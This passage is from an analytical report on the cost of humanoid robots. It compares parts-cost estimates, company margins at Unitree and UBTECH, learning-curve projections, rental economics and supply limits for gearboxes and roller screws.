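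The longest-range forecast is from the consultancy Roland Berger, whose *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects that parts in 2035 will cost $11,000 for an advanced full-size robot and $3,900 for a smaller one with basic functions. Its market totals imply output of about 15 million a year of each, so the forecast assumes that the industry will make hundreds of times as many humanoids as in 2026.

| Robot | Parts cost | Suppliers and volume | Source |
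|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, 2026 | $8,976 | Chinese, current output | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Typical humanoid, 2025 | $35,000 | Mostly Chinese | Bank of America Institute |
| Typical humanoid, 2030 | Under $17,000 | Mostly Chinese, over 1 million a year worldwide | Bank of America Institute |
| Pilot-stage robots | $90,000 to $100,000 | Very low volume | Bank of America Institute |
| Optimus Gen 2 | About $55,000 | – | Miller |
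| Optimus V3, late 2026 | Above $60,000, including manufacturing | – | Counterpoint Research |
| Humanoid, 2025 | About $46,000 | Chinese | Morgan Stanley, quoted by Trader Joe |
| Humanoid, 2025 | Nearly $130,000 | Non-Chinese | Morgan Stanley, quoted by Trader Joe |
| Average humanoid, 2026 | About $100,000 | Current volumes | Sparenblek and colleagues |
| Average humanoid, later | $20,000 to $30,000 | Over 10,000 a year per model | Sparenblek and colleagues |
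| Advanced humanoid, 2035 | $11,000 | About 15 million a year | Roland Berger |

The G1 estimate is the most trustworthy because it is based on prices for the actual components of a robot on sale. But few other humanoids are as small or as simple, so it is also the least representative.

### Where the money goes

Analysts agree that a humanoid's joints cost more than any of its other parts. Their estimates of the remaining cost shares differ, partly because they group the same parts differently.

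| Subsystem | McKinsey, 2026 | Sparenblek and colleagues, mainly Optimus | Bank of America Institute, 2030 | Roland Berger, advanced robot, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | About 56% | 51% | 36% |
| Hands | Mostly within actuators and sensors | – | 19% | 13% |
| Sensors | 10–20% | 10–20% | 4% | – |
| Computer and control | 10–15% | – | 10% | – |
| Battery and power | 5–10% | Under 15% | 4% | – |
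| Structure | 5–10% | – | Probably within "others" | – |
| Others | 10–15% | – | 12% | – |

Roland Berger's actuator share looks low because it covers mainly motors and reducers, with encoders, drive circuits, torque sensors and bearings listed separately. Bank of America includes the drive, encoder and force sensor in the price of each actuator, which partly explains why its sensor share is only 4 percent. Of a $17,000 total, that would be $680 for cameras, lidar and any other sensors outside the joints.

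The research firm Interact Analysis found that joints make up over 50 percent of the bill of materials in simple humanoids and over 30 percent in elaborate ones, according to *BOM Costs*, a glossary entry by the British robot maker Humanoid. The joints' share is lower in elaborate robots because better hands and sensors increase the total, so a high share for actuators doesn't mean that a robot has expensive actuators.

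In Optimus Gen 2, the legs and related hardware cost about $21,000, or 38.6 percent of the total parts cost, and the hands cost about $9,500, or 17.2 percent. Legs are expensive because their joints support the whole robot and its load, so they need the largest motors and the strongest screws or gearboxes. A maker that put the same upper body on wheels would save up to $21,000, minus the price of the wheeled base.

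The computer accounts for less of the cost than one might expect, given that software is a humanoid's main weakness. Most makers buy a standard module, often from Nvidia's Jetson series, and McKinsey counts computing and batteries among the parts that benefit most from existing industries. Makers can buy a more powerful computing module from a catalogue, but they usually can't buy a better knee joint that way.

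### Why the estimates differ severalfold

Tesla said its 2022 Optimus design weighed roughly 73 kg, about twice as much as the G1, and had 28 actuators in the body. A heavier robot needs more torque in every leg joint, and therefore more copper, more magnet material and thicker gears.

Each joint in Unitree's G1 costs about $195 to $275, if actuators make up 50 to 70 percent of the robot's BOM and the version that Knuhtsen and colleagues priced has 23 motors. For Bank of America's typical robot, the cost per joint would have been about $595 in 2025, assuming that actuators already had their 2030 share of 51 percent, and would fall to about $290 by 2030. On these estimates, Unitree already pays slightly less per joint than the bank expects a typical maker to pay in 2030, although its joints are smaller and weaker.

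Design choices also explain part of the gap, since the G1 uses only rotary joints with cheap planetary gearboxes. Bank of America Institute says other makers could save money the same way, by putting planetary gearboxes in the legs, replacing roller screws with simpler ball screws, or using only rotary joints. Some may also leave out the lidar and rely on cameras alone.

Hands vary more between designs than any other part. Those on the market have between 6 and 42 degrees of freedom, compared with 27 for a human hand. Bank of America's robot has the minimum of six, which the bank says can support 60 to 70 percent of a human hand's functions. McKinsey counts 50 actuators in the hands of the third Optimus and 28 in its body.

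Counterpoint Research estimates that these hands, with 22 degrees of freedom, account for nearly 20 percent of the V3's bill of materials. If the V3's parts cost $50,000 to $60,000, the hands would cost about $10,000 to $12,000, more than all the parts of a G1. A buyer who only needs to move plastic bins would be paying for dexterity they don't need, though the cheaper G1 may be useless for assembling small parts.

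Parts are cheaper in larger volumes because suppliers can spread their fixed costs over more units. Suppose a supplier spends $1 million on tools to make a custom gearbox. The tools add $1,000 to the price of each gearbox if it sells 1,000, but only $10 if it sells 100,000. At 20 gearboxes per robot, those volumes would supply 50 and 5,000 robots. A pilot-stage robot full of custom parts can therefore cost several times as much as the same design in regular production.

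Suppliers won't build dedicated production lines until they expect large orders, which customers won't place until costs fall. McKinsey finds that most humanoid makers respond by designing parts themselves or developing them with a few partners. This speeds up their work, but each maker then pays for its own version of the same joint.

Bank of America links its $17,000 figure to production of about a million robots a year, while Sparenblek and colleagues expect $20,000 to $30,000 at 10,000 a year. The two production volumes are closer than they look because the bank's million covers the whole industry, while Sparenblek and colleagues mean one model from one maker. If 50 companies divided a million robots equally, each would make 20,000.

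Unitree's example partly supports the lower threshold. Its sales in early 2026 suggest output of nearly 10,000 G1s a year, and the parts for each one cost well under $20,000. But Unitree had already spent years making similar joints for robot dogs, and it develops its own motors, gearboxes, lidars and depth cameras. A new company that built 10,000 full-size robots would be unlikely to match its costs.

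### The price of avoiding Chinese parts

Morgan Stanley's two figures imply that a humanoid without Chinese parts costs 2.8 times as much as one with them. Knuhtsen and colleagues give a much smaller difference, with Chinese components generally 20 to 40 percent cheaper than Western equivalents. At that difference, a non-Chinese version of the $46,000 robot would cost about $58,000 to $77,000.

The gap is wider for the most important parts. A strain wave gearbox from Leaderdrive, a Chinese supplier, sometimes costs a third as much as one from Harmonic Drive, the Japanese company that leads the field. Unitree makes its own motors for as little as 30 to 40 percent of what Western ones cost. Roland Berger finds that American supply-chain rules and export controls force makers to pay two to three times as much for critical components.

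Actuators and hands make up 70 percent of Bank of America's BOM for 2030. If they cost twice as much outside China and everything else costs 25 percent more, the $46,000 robot would cost roughly $82,000. If they cost three times as much and everything else costs 67 percent more, it would cost roughly $120,000. Morgan Stanley's figure of nearly $130,000 is therefore possible, but it is slightly higher than the total when every part is priced at its worst case.

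That seems too pessimistic for parts that many countries make. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of production capacity at 30 percent for driver boards and power electronics and 40 percent each for precision bearings and encoders. A maker that avoids China still has plenty of suppliers for these parts. Permanent magnets are the exception, because China has 90 percent of capacity, and obtaining them at all is as much of a problem as their price.

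Few makers pay the full premium today. Sparenblek and colleagues estimate that American humanoid companies buy 50 to 70 percent of their actuators and related components from Chinese suppliers. The $130,000 robot is mostly hypothetical, an estimate of what a company might have to spend if trade rules cut it off from China. Analysts told Sun, in *Tesla can't make Optimus robot US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say*, that Tesla's cost target could be out of reach without Chinese suppliers.

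Cheaper parts can also be less reliable. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider Harmonic Drive the leader in reliability, even though Leaderdrive has worked on the same kind of gearbox for more than 20 years. A bill of materials shows the saving from a cheaper gearbox but not how soon it wears out.

### What a bill of materials leaves out

A BOM excludes assembly, calibration, testing and the cost of robots that fail. If the maker scraps the failures, the cost of each good robot is:

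unit cost = (parts + assembly + calibration and testing) ÷ share of robots that pass

If each robot takes $35,000 of parts and $5,000 of labor to build, and the 10 percent that fail testing are scrapped, each working robot costs about $44,400. Makers repair most faulty robots, so the added cost is usually smaller. But early production lines can have much lower pass rates, and repairs require skilled workers.

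In Roland Berger's optimistic scenario for 2035, the industry spends $223 billion on components and another $113 billion, or about 51 cents per dollar of components, on assembly, labour, energy and overhead. At the same ratio, a G1 with $8,976 of parts would cost Unitree about $13,500 to make. The ratio comes from a forecast for a far larger industry, so it is only a rough guide to a factory in 2026.

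Development can cost more per robot than the parts. Unitree plans to spend almost $300 million on AI research and development, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. That would add about $15,000 per robot if spread over 20,000 humanoids, well above the cost of the G1's parts, but only about $1,500 if spread over 200,000.

Training data is also a cost that a company can spread across its robots. Sparenblek and colleagues report that an hour of high-quality demonstration, in which a person guides a robot through a task, cost about $118 in early 2026, down from $340 two years earlier. They expect a complex task to need several hundred to thousands of hours. At 1,000 hours, teaching one task would cost $118,000, which is about $12 per robot for a company with 10,000 robots doing that task and $23,600 per robot for a company with five.

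A BOM doesn't include repairs. Roland Berger finds that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use. If Optimus Gen 2 needed a new pair every year at $9,500, three years of work would require two extra pairs, or $19,000. That would add about a third to its original parts cost, excluding any other repairs. As of May 2026, Tesla had not published solid data on how long the hands and joints of Optimus last or what servicing costs, according to Sparenblek and colleagues.

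## Selling prices, margins and how fast costs fall

The published accounts of Unitree and UBTECH show what customers paid, and Unitree's also show what its average humanoid cost to make. In 2025 Unitree's average cost was about $8,800, slightly less than the $8,976 that Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate for the parts of a G1 alone.

### List prices

| Class | Robot | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Toy-like | Noetix Bumi | Under $1,600 |
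| Small, for the home | PrimeBOT Q1 | 19,999 yuan, about $3,000 |
| Small, for research and shows | Unitree R1 Air | 29,900 yuan, about $4,300 |
| Small, for research and shows | Unitree G1 | 85,000 yuan (about $12,200) in China, $13,500 abroad |
| Full-size companion | UBTECH U1 | From 119,800 yuan, about $17,200 |
| Home helper | 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month |
| Full-size | Matrix Robotics | $99,000 |
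| Full-size, mostly industrial | UBTECH's range in early 2026 | About $95,000 on average, with services |

Unitree's yuan prices come from *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026), a report on the company's online investor briefing. Lichtenberg gives the monthly fee for NEO, and 1X announced the purchase price when it opened orders in October 2025. The U1's starting price is probably for the "semi-torso" version, the simplest of UBTECH's three versions.

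List prices are usually for the least capable version. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 166,400 yuan in 2025, nearly twice the starting price of a G1. According to Yicai Global, comparable robots from other countries cost $30,000 to over $130,000, though few foreign makers sell anything quite like a G1.

### Average revenue per robot

IDC's figures for 2025, as reported by CGTN (2026), give an average for the whole industry:

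$440 million ÷ 18,000 robots ≈ $24,000

UBTECH's sales of full-size humanoids in the same year, as reported by Shenzhen Daily, give a much higher one:

$118 million ÷ 1,079 robots ≈ $109,000

The first average is a poor guide to what a factory would pay for a robot that can do its work. Entertainment and performances were the largest use in IDC's count, while manufacturing and warehousing came last. Full-size robots brought in 41.6 percent of the revenue, or about $183 million. AgiBot and UBTECH alone sold nearly 2,400 full-size robots, leaving at most 15,600 smaller ones, which averaged at least $16,000 each.

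UBTECH's average of $109,000 isn't typical of full-size robots either. If AgiBot's 1,300 full-size robots had accounted for all of the remaining $65 million, they would have averaged $50,000. Other companies also sold full-size models, so their average was probably lower. One reason for the gap is that UBTECH's revenue covers "products and services". The services include designing a solution for the customer's site, testing it with remote operators, collecting data and training the AI model. UBTECH's average is therefore closer to the price of a robot plus the engineering needed to deploy it. If IDC leaves out services, UBTECH's share of the $183 million would also be smaller and its rivals' share larger.

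In the first half of 2026, UBTECH earned 590.3 million yuan in revenue from 921 full-size humanoids, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). That is an average of 641,000 yuan each, 16 percent less than in 2025. KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026) converts the revenue to $87.6 million, or about $95,000 per robot. The average will probably fall much further in the second half, when the cheaper U1 enters the total, even if the price of a Walker S2 doesn't change.

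### What Unitree spends to make one humanoid

Unitree's prospectus gives the number of humanoids sold, the revenue from them and the total cost of producing them. Dividing the total cost by the number sold gives the cost of one:

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Cost per robot | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 yuan | 73,200 yuan | 87.7% |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 yuan | 80,100 yuan | 69.3% |
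| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 yuan | 61,300 yuan | 63.2% |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. Those costs include materials, assembly labour, factory overhead and, under current Chinese accounting rules, warranty repairs, but not research, marketing or management. Unitree spent about $8,800 producing each humanoid in 2025 and sold it for about $24,000. These figures use an exchange rate of 6.95 yuan to the dollar, which is implied by UBTECH's 2025 revenue in the two currencies.

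Materials made up 82 percent of production costs across all of Unitree's products. At that share, an average humanoid would contain about $7,200 of parts. The actual figure is somewhat higher, since Unitree says materials make up a larger share of costs for humanoids than for its other robots. The estimate of $8,976 for the G1's parts is therefore between 2 and 25 percent above the company's average parts cost per humanoid. This is close agreement for an outside estimate, although the average also includes cheaper R1s and more expensive full-size models.

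The accounts also give a better idea of assembly costs. Unitree spends about 22 cents on labour and overhead per dollar of materials, less than half the 51 cents in Roland Berger's scenario for 2035. A G1 with $8,976 of parts would cost about $11,000 to make at Unitree's ratio, rather than $13,500 at Roland Berger's.

Unitree probably makes little money on the cheapest G1. If the Chinese price of 85,000 yuan includes 13 percent value-added tax, Unitree keeps about 75,200 yuan. At the 2025 average production cost per robot, that would leave a gross margin of only 18 percent. Most of the profit must then come from customers who buy the more expensive versions, and a price cut on the basic model is weak evidence of what those customers pay.

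### UBTECH's margins

UBTECH doesn't give a separate margin for humanoids in its main results, so the comparison has to use company-wide figures.

| Gross margin, all products | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 44.8% | 57.2% | 60.4% | 50.6%, third quarter |
| UBTECH | 31.5% | 28.7% | 37.7% | 44.7%, first half |
| Leju | 50.5% | 44.3% | 40.8% | – |

UBTECH's margin is lower partly because it sells many other things, including lawnmowers and cat litter boxes. It attributes the recent rise in its margin to humanoids. Because they earn more than the company's average margin of 44.7 percent, a $95,000 robot must cost less than about $53,000 to supply, including the services that come with it.

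This result is consistent with Morgan Stanley's estimate of $46,000 for a humanoid with Chinese parts, and with Bank of America's $35,000. Sparenblek and colleagues give an average of $100,000, which doesn't match the result, at least for UBTECH, but may fit low-volume Western makers better.

A company can have a healthy gross margin and still lose money. In the first half of 2026, UBTECH spent 24 percent of its revenue on research, 19 percent on selling and 12 percent on administration. Together these exceeded its gross margin, and it lost 338.8 million yuan. Unitree made money in 2025 because it spent under 9 percent of its revenue on research and about the same on selling.

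Unitree's advantage is shrinking. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) reports that Unitree's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 70 percent higher than a year earlier, but its profit was 17 percent lower. Research spending reached 19 percent of revenue, mostly because of AI models and the computing power to train them. Gross margin fell from 58.4 percent to 50.6 percent, according to *宇树上市首份季报* (Z Finance, 2026).

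### How a learning curve works

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found the same pattern in many products and call it a learning curve, or Wright's law:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

The exponent b sets how steep the curve is. Every doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). With b = 0.322, the multiplier is 0.8, so each doubling lowers the cost by 20 percent.

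Suppose the first robot costs $200,000 to make. After about ten doublings of output, the 1,000th costs about $21,600, and the 2,000th costs $17,300. After about ten more doublings, the millionth would cost about $2,300. No forecaster expects an adult-sized humanoid to cost that little to make, so the curve would have to flatten well before then, perhaps because each robot still needs a certain amount of copper, steel and magnets.

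The formula also shows why small makers can report large savings. A company that has built 100 robots needs to build 100 more for its next doubling, while one that has built 100,000 needs to build another 100,000.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran the best general test of Wright's law in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, mainly chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. Using only the data available at earlier dates, they made forecasts with six formulas and compared them with actual later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a simpler rule, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, did almost as well.

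The two rules perform alike because output in most of these industries grew exponentially, so it doubled at regular intervals. That makes it hard to tell whether building more units lowers costs or whether costs fall over time for other reasons, such as advances elsewhere. The difference matters a lot for humanoids, because a company or government can make robots cheaper by ordering more of them now only if building more units lowers costs. Otherwise, a rushed order mostly buys expensive robots.

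The American fund manager ARK Invest has applied Wright's law directly to robots, but it gives its figure without the cost and output data needed to check it. The figure is weak evidence compared with a maker's audited accounts.

Forecasts of cost and output together also imply a learning rate. Bank of America forecasts that the cost of a humanoid's parts will fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030. Its shipment forecast implies roughly 2.4 million humanoids by then, or nearly seven doublings from about 20,000, so costs would have to fall about 10 percent per doubling. Tesla wants to cut the cost of a robot from over $60,000 to under $20,000. If it has built about 10,000 robots by the end of 2026 and reaches its target after a million, its costs would have to fall about 15 percent per doubling. Neither rate is extraordinary for a manufactured product, but it is more doubtful that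 either company's output forecast will be met.

### What Unitree's prices and costs show

Unitree sells humanoids and robot dogs, and its prospectus gives average production costs and selling prices for both. The average cost of making a robot dog fell from 21,500 yuan in 2023 to 15,600 in 2024 and 13,100 in 2025. The average selling price fell more slowly over the same period, from 38,300 yuan to 30,300.

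Unitree sold 33,294 dogs and 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Gasgoo reports another 2,403 dogs in 2022. These totals, taken at the end of each year, give the following rates:

| Product and period | Doublings of total sales | Fall in price per doubling | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
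| Humanoids, 2024 to 2025 | 3.8 | 11% | 7% |
| Robot dogs, 2023 to 2025 | 2.7 | 8% | 17% |

The rate for robot dogs is a little low because it leaves out those sold before 2022. If 3,000 were sold before then, the cost fell about 20 percent per doubling.

Unitree's prices fell faster for humanoids than for robot dogs, but its costs fell faster for dogs. It kept much of what it saved on dogs, so its margin on them rose from 44 to 57 percent. On humanoids, it cut prices much faster than costs.

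The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell by 94,000 yuan between 2024 and 2025. Lower production costs accounted for only about 18,800 yuan of that drop, and the other 80 percent came out of the company's gross profit per robot. Since 2023, the average price has fallen 72 percent and the production cost 16 percent. Unitree treats the five robots it sold in 2023 as a special case, because commercial humanoids were rare then and buyers cared little about price.

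Companies can cut prices by accepting thinner margins, but only until the price reaches the production cost. At its 2025 production cost, Unitree could have cut its average price by another 63 percent before losing money on each robot, but that would have left nothing for research. Competition seems to be pushing the industry toward thinner margins. 胡 notes that prices of some models are falling and that Unitree now faces more rivals in robot dogs as well.

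Even the 18,800 yuan isn't all due to learning. In 2024 Unitree's humanoids included more of the full-size H1, which costs more to make than the G1. If a quarter of that year's robots were H1s that cost 140,000 yuan and the rest were G1s that cost 60,000, the average would be 80,000 yuan. Dropping the H1 would lower the average to 60,000 without any improvement in how Unitree builds either model. Adding the R1 also lowers the average. The R1 Air sells for less than half of what an average humanoid cost to make in 2025, so it must cost much less to make unless Unitree sells it at a loss.

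The 7 percent rate may understate learning because it ignores Unitree's earlier experience with robot dogs. At 12 joint motors per dog and 23 per humanoid, the company had sold about 160,000 motors by the end of 2024 and 560,000 by the end of 2025. By this count, cumulative sales doubled 1.8 times instead of 3.8, so the same fall in cost works out to 14 percent per doubling.

Wang Feng, Unitree's finance chief, told investors that the savings came from better production and cheaper purchasing, 郑 reported. There is some support for this in the fall in direct labour from 12.4 to 8.1 percent of production costs in 2025. Unitree attributes that fall to standard procedures, more practised workers and the shift towards humanoids, which need more materials.

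Direct subsidies explain little of Unitree's low production cost. The company received 17.7 million yuan in government grants in 2025, about 1 percent of its revenue. Tax breaks were worth more, at 104 million yuan, or 28 percent of profit before tax. Neither appears in the production cost of 61,300 yuan, because Unitree records grants as separate income and most of the tax breaks reduce its tax bill. Subsidies to its suppliers could still lower what it pays for parts, and state customers add to its sales volume, but its accounts don't show how much these affect its costs.

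A plausible learning rate for Unitree is therefore between 7 and 17 percent, though product mix makes both ends uncertain. Five more doublings would take its total from 5,632 humanoids to about 180,000. The average cost per humanoid would fall from $8,800 to about $6,100 at the low rate, or $3,500 at the high one. Larger factory robots would start from a much higher cost, and none has a comparable record yet.

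### Paying by the month or the hour

NEO's $499 monthly subscription adds up to the robot's $20,000 purchase price in about 40 months. The fee works out to about $8 an hour if the robot works two hours a day, or about $2 if it works eight. Under such a plan, the maker bears most of the cost of repairs and lost time, so the fee makes sense for 1X only if the robot lasts several years or costs much less than $20,000 to make.

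If 1X pays an employee $20 an hour to steer robots remotely, 25 hours a month on one household's robot would use up the entire subscription fee of about $500. A subscription at this price therefore depends on the robot doing most chores by itself.

For a factory, the useful comparison is the cost of getting as much done as one person does in an hour:

cost per human-hour of work = (robot cost per hour + supervision per hour) ÷ speed relative to a person

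A robot bought at UBTECH's recent average price of $95,000 would cost $137,750 over a three-year life, including a yearly service contract at 15 percent of the price. If it works two shifts a day for 250 days a year, it runs for 12,000 hours, at $11.50 an hour. If one person who costs $20 an hour looks after five robots, that adds $4 an hour. Electricity adds only a few cents. The first row of the table assumes the robot works at half a person's speed, the most that UBTECH claimed for the Walker S2 in January.

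| Robot price | Speed relative to a person | Shifts a day | Cost per human-hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95,000 | Half | 2 | $31 |
| $95,000 | Half | 1 | $54 |
| $47,500 | Half | 2 | $19 |
| $95,000 | Equal | 2 | $15 |

At $31, the robot would probably cost more than an American warehouse worker and several times as much as a Chinese factory worker. Doubling its speed would lower the cost of its work more than halving its price, because a faster robot also needs less supervision for the same work. Better software could therefore save customers more than several doublings of production.

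Under pay-per-use, the customer pays for each hour worked or item moved, so the maker bears the risk of idle time. A robot that costs $11.50 an hour on two shifts costs $23 an hour on one, excluding supervision, so a maker that sets its fee for two shifts loses money when the customer has work for only one. A warehouse operator that isn't sure how long a humanoid will last, or how often it will stop, has good reason to prefer an arrangement like GXO's with Agility.

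## Supply of gearboxes, screws and motors

Forecasts of cheaper humanoids depend on suppliers making many more joints than they do today. Denain and Rivière of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the world's current output of precision gearboxes could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. Counterpoint's figures suggest 54,000 to 64,000 shipments in 2026, so shipments could grow eight- or ninefold before gearboxes ran short. But the estimate assumes that humanoid makers get every gearbox, and one of its inputs looks too high.

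### Three kinds of reducer

In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a small "sun" gear at the centre. Three or more planet gears sit around the sun and also mesh with teeth on the inside of a fixed outer ring. As the sun turns, the planets roll around the ring and carry the joint's output with them:

gear ratio = 1 + (teeth on the ring ÷ teeth on the sun)

In a planetary gearbox, a ring with 72 teeth and a sun with 18 give a ratio of 5, and two such stages in a row give 25. Many firms can cut these gears cheaply, but precise ones are harder to make because they need low backlash, the slight play between meshing teeth. A tenth of a degree of play at the shoulder moves a hand 60 cm away by about 1 mm. To reduce backlash, the maker has to grind the teeth after cutting them and space the planets evenly enough to share the load. Kollmorgen's *Building Humanoid Robots* (2023) rates planetary gears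 well for cost and efficiency but poorly for backlash. They suit thighs and other load-bearing joints, where a millimetre of play does little harm.

In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre bearing pushes a disc with rounded lobes, rather than ordinary teeth, around the inside of a ring of pins. The disc has one lobe fewer than there are pins, so each turn of the bearing moves it back by one lobe. With 40 lobes and 41 pins, the reduction ratio is 40. Versions for robots usually put a planetary stage in front, and Ansys' *Cycloidal Reducer* lists planetary gears, cycloid discs and bearings as the main components. Many pins carry the load at once, so the reducer survives shocks that would damage a small gear, which makes it common in industrial arms and humanoid elbows. But a small error in the disc's curve puts most of the load on a few pins, and they wear out early.

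In a strain wave reducer, or harmonic reducer, an oval plug turns inside a thin steel cup with teeth around its rim. The plug bends the cup, pressing two opposite sides of the rim into a rigid toothed ring. The ring has slightly more teeth than the cup. If the cup has 200 and the ring 202, each turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth, so the ratio is 200 ÷ 2, or 100. The American Gear Manufacturers Association (AGMA, 2025) gives ratios of 100 to 300 for industrial robots, with very little backlash. The reducer is also short and light, so designers put it in wrists and other cramped joints.

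The cup is the difficult part because repeated bending can turn a tiny flaw in its steel into a crack. Each point on the rim bends outward twice per turn of the plug, or 240,000 times an hour in a joint that turns at 20 revolutions a minute with a gear ratio of 100.

Leaderdrive, the largest Chinese maker, told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in a July 2026 reply that a reducer takes one to three months to make (绿的谐波, the company's Chinese name, 2026). The forged blanks have to rest before machining so that stresses inside the metal can relax. Some of the special steel is slow to arrive, so the company generally keeps three years' supply.

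### Roller screws and the machines that grind them

A planetary roller screw has a threaded shaft surrounded by a ring of thin threaded rollers, with a nut around them. When the motor turns the shaft, the rollers roll between the shaft and the nut, and the nut moves along the shaft. A ball screw uses steel balls instead of rollers. According to KGG's *The Application of Planetary Roller Screws in Humanoid Robots and Market Development*, rollers provide more points of contact than balls, so the screw carries more load, flexes less and lasts longer. Designers can use screws in a robot's knees, hips, elbows, ankles and spine, according to MTDCNC's *Junker grinding and threading technologies power precision motion in humanoid robotics*.

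The extra contact helps only if all the threads fit, because a roller that is a few micrometres too thick takes more than its share of the load. *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws*, by the machine-tool maker EMAG, describes the early steps. A lathe shapes a steel cylinder, leaving a little extra metal everywhere, and a drill bores out the centre. Heat treatment then hardens the steel but also distorts it slightly, and only a grinding wheel can bring a hardened thread to its final shape. The nut is harder to grind than the shaft because the wheel has to reach inside a long, narrow tube on a thin arm that tends to vibrate.

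Leaderdrive calls thread grinding the main obstacle to making these screws in volume. It says only a few German and Japanese firms sell good enough grinders, and delivery takes 12 to 24 months. One German maker quotes €600,000 to €1 million per machine. Leaderdrive pays 1.5 to 2 million yuan (about $215,000 to $290,000) for a grinder from Jiangsu Juanji, a Chinese firm. Leaderdrive says this machine can grind long nuts at least twice as fast as imported ones, and that up to 80 percent of the screws in a batch pass inspection.

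Those claims deserve some caution because Leaderdrive's controlling shareholders also control Jiangsu Juanji, and the stock exchange had asked Leaderdrive to justify buying from it. An 80 percent yield, if true, would still mean scrapping or reworking one screw in five.

Building a million robots a year would require roughly 2,900 grinders to make their roller screws. This assumes that each robot uses 14 screws, the number of linear actuators in Bank of America's typical humanoid, and that each grinder spends an hour on a screw, runs 6,000 hours a year and has an 80 percent yield. At 2 million yuan each, the grinders would cost about $840 million, or $840 for each robot of yearly capacity. The industry could afford that, but getting the machines delivered might be harder, since the few firms that build them have never had orders on that scale.

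### Epoch AI's ceiling

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot:

most humanoids per year = world output of the part ÷ number per humanoid

| Part | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | About 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | About 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | About 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |
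| Torque sensors | – | – | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | – | – | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | – | – | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | – | – | About 4,500,000 |

The scarcest part limits how many robots can be built, since each robot needs all of its parts. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are nowhere near scarce enough to limit production. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras the world already makes each year.

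If shipments kept doubling every eight months from their rate in the third quarter of 2026, they would reach 500,000 a year around August 2028. But building that many humanoids would take the world's entire output of reducers, including those that now go into industrial arms. If half of the 570,000 arms built in 2025 used four cycloidal reducers each, about 860,000 reducers would remain, enough for 215,000 humanoids, a level shipments would reach by about October 2027. Humanoid makers could outbid some arm makers, but reducer suppliers would be reluctant to abandon customers of 20 years for an industry that may not last.

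Robot dogs use a smaller share of precision planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière's figures imply four per robot dog, so the 81,000 built in 2025 used about 11 percent of the supply.

The strain wave figure of 12 million looks too high. Leaderdrive made 433,700 of these reducers in 2025, according to the second part of its reply, 绿的谐波. Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026) puts its share of the world market at about 15 percent. If that is a share of units, world production was about 2.9 million. If it is a share of revenue, the total is probably lower still, because Leaderdrive charges less than its Japanese rival.

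Adding up capacity gives a somewhat higher number. Harmonic Drive Systems, the Japanese leader, can make 3.47 million reducers in 2026, according to CFi.CN's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026). Leaderdrive and Laifual, the next Chinese maker, bring the total to about 4.7 million. Smaller firms would have to supply more than seven million to reach 12 million, which seems unlikely unless the figure includes many simple or miniature gears. At 12 per robot, 2.9 to 4.7 million reducers would be enough for at most 240,000 to 390,000 humanoids. Strain wave gears would then be the scarcest part, even if none went to industrial arms.

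The roller screw figure is also hard to confirm. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032* puts production of roller screws for humanoids at about 15,700 in 2025, enough for about 1,100 robots at 14 per robot. Denain and Rivière's ceiling requires at least 1.5 million screws a year, even at one per robot. Most of those must be for machine tools, aircraft and other equipment, and a factory set up to make large industrial screws may not be able to make ones small enough for a robot's shin. Tesla may build 8,000 to 17,000 Optimus robots in 2026. If each uses 14 roller screws, Tesla's suppliers would have to make 7 to 15 times as many as the whole industry apparently made for humanoids in 2025.

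### Hands raise the count and simpler joints lower it

Denain and Rivière's parts list is for a robot with fairly simple hands. They say the current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and warn that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if other makers use similar hands.

Fifty is more likely the total for both hands. McKinsey counts it that way, and Tesla said in late 2024 that each hand had 22 degrees of freedom, with three more in the wrist and forearm, which makes 50 for the pair. Adding 50 reducers to the 22 in Denain and Rivière's robot gives 72, slightly more than triple, so their warning holds even on the lower count. If each hand had 50, the total would be 122.

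Building a million robots a year with hands like these would take 50 million miniature actuators, which today's suppliers of hip and shoulder gearboxes may not be able to make. 张佳星's *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫* (2026) describes an industry round table in August at which the founder of a materials company said that motors only 6 to 8 mm across were straining manufacturing methods and the magnetic materials inside them. Another executive said that robot makers often had to develop parts themselves because nothing on the market performed well enough.

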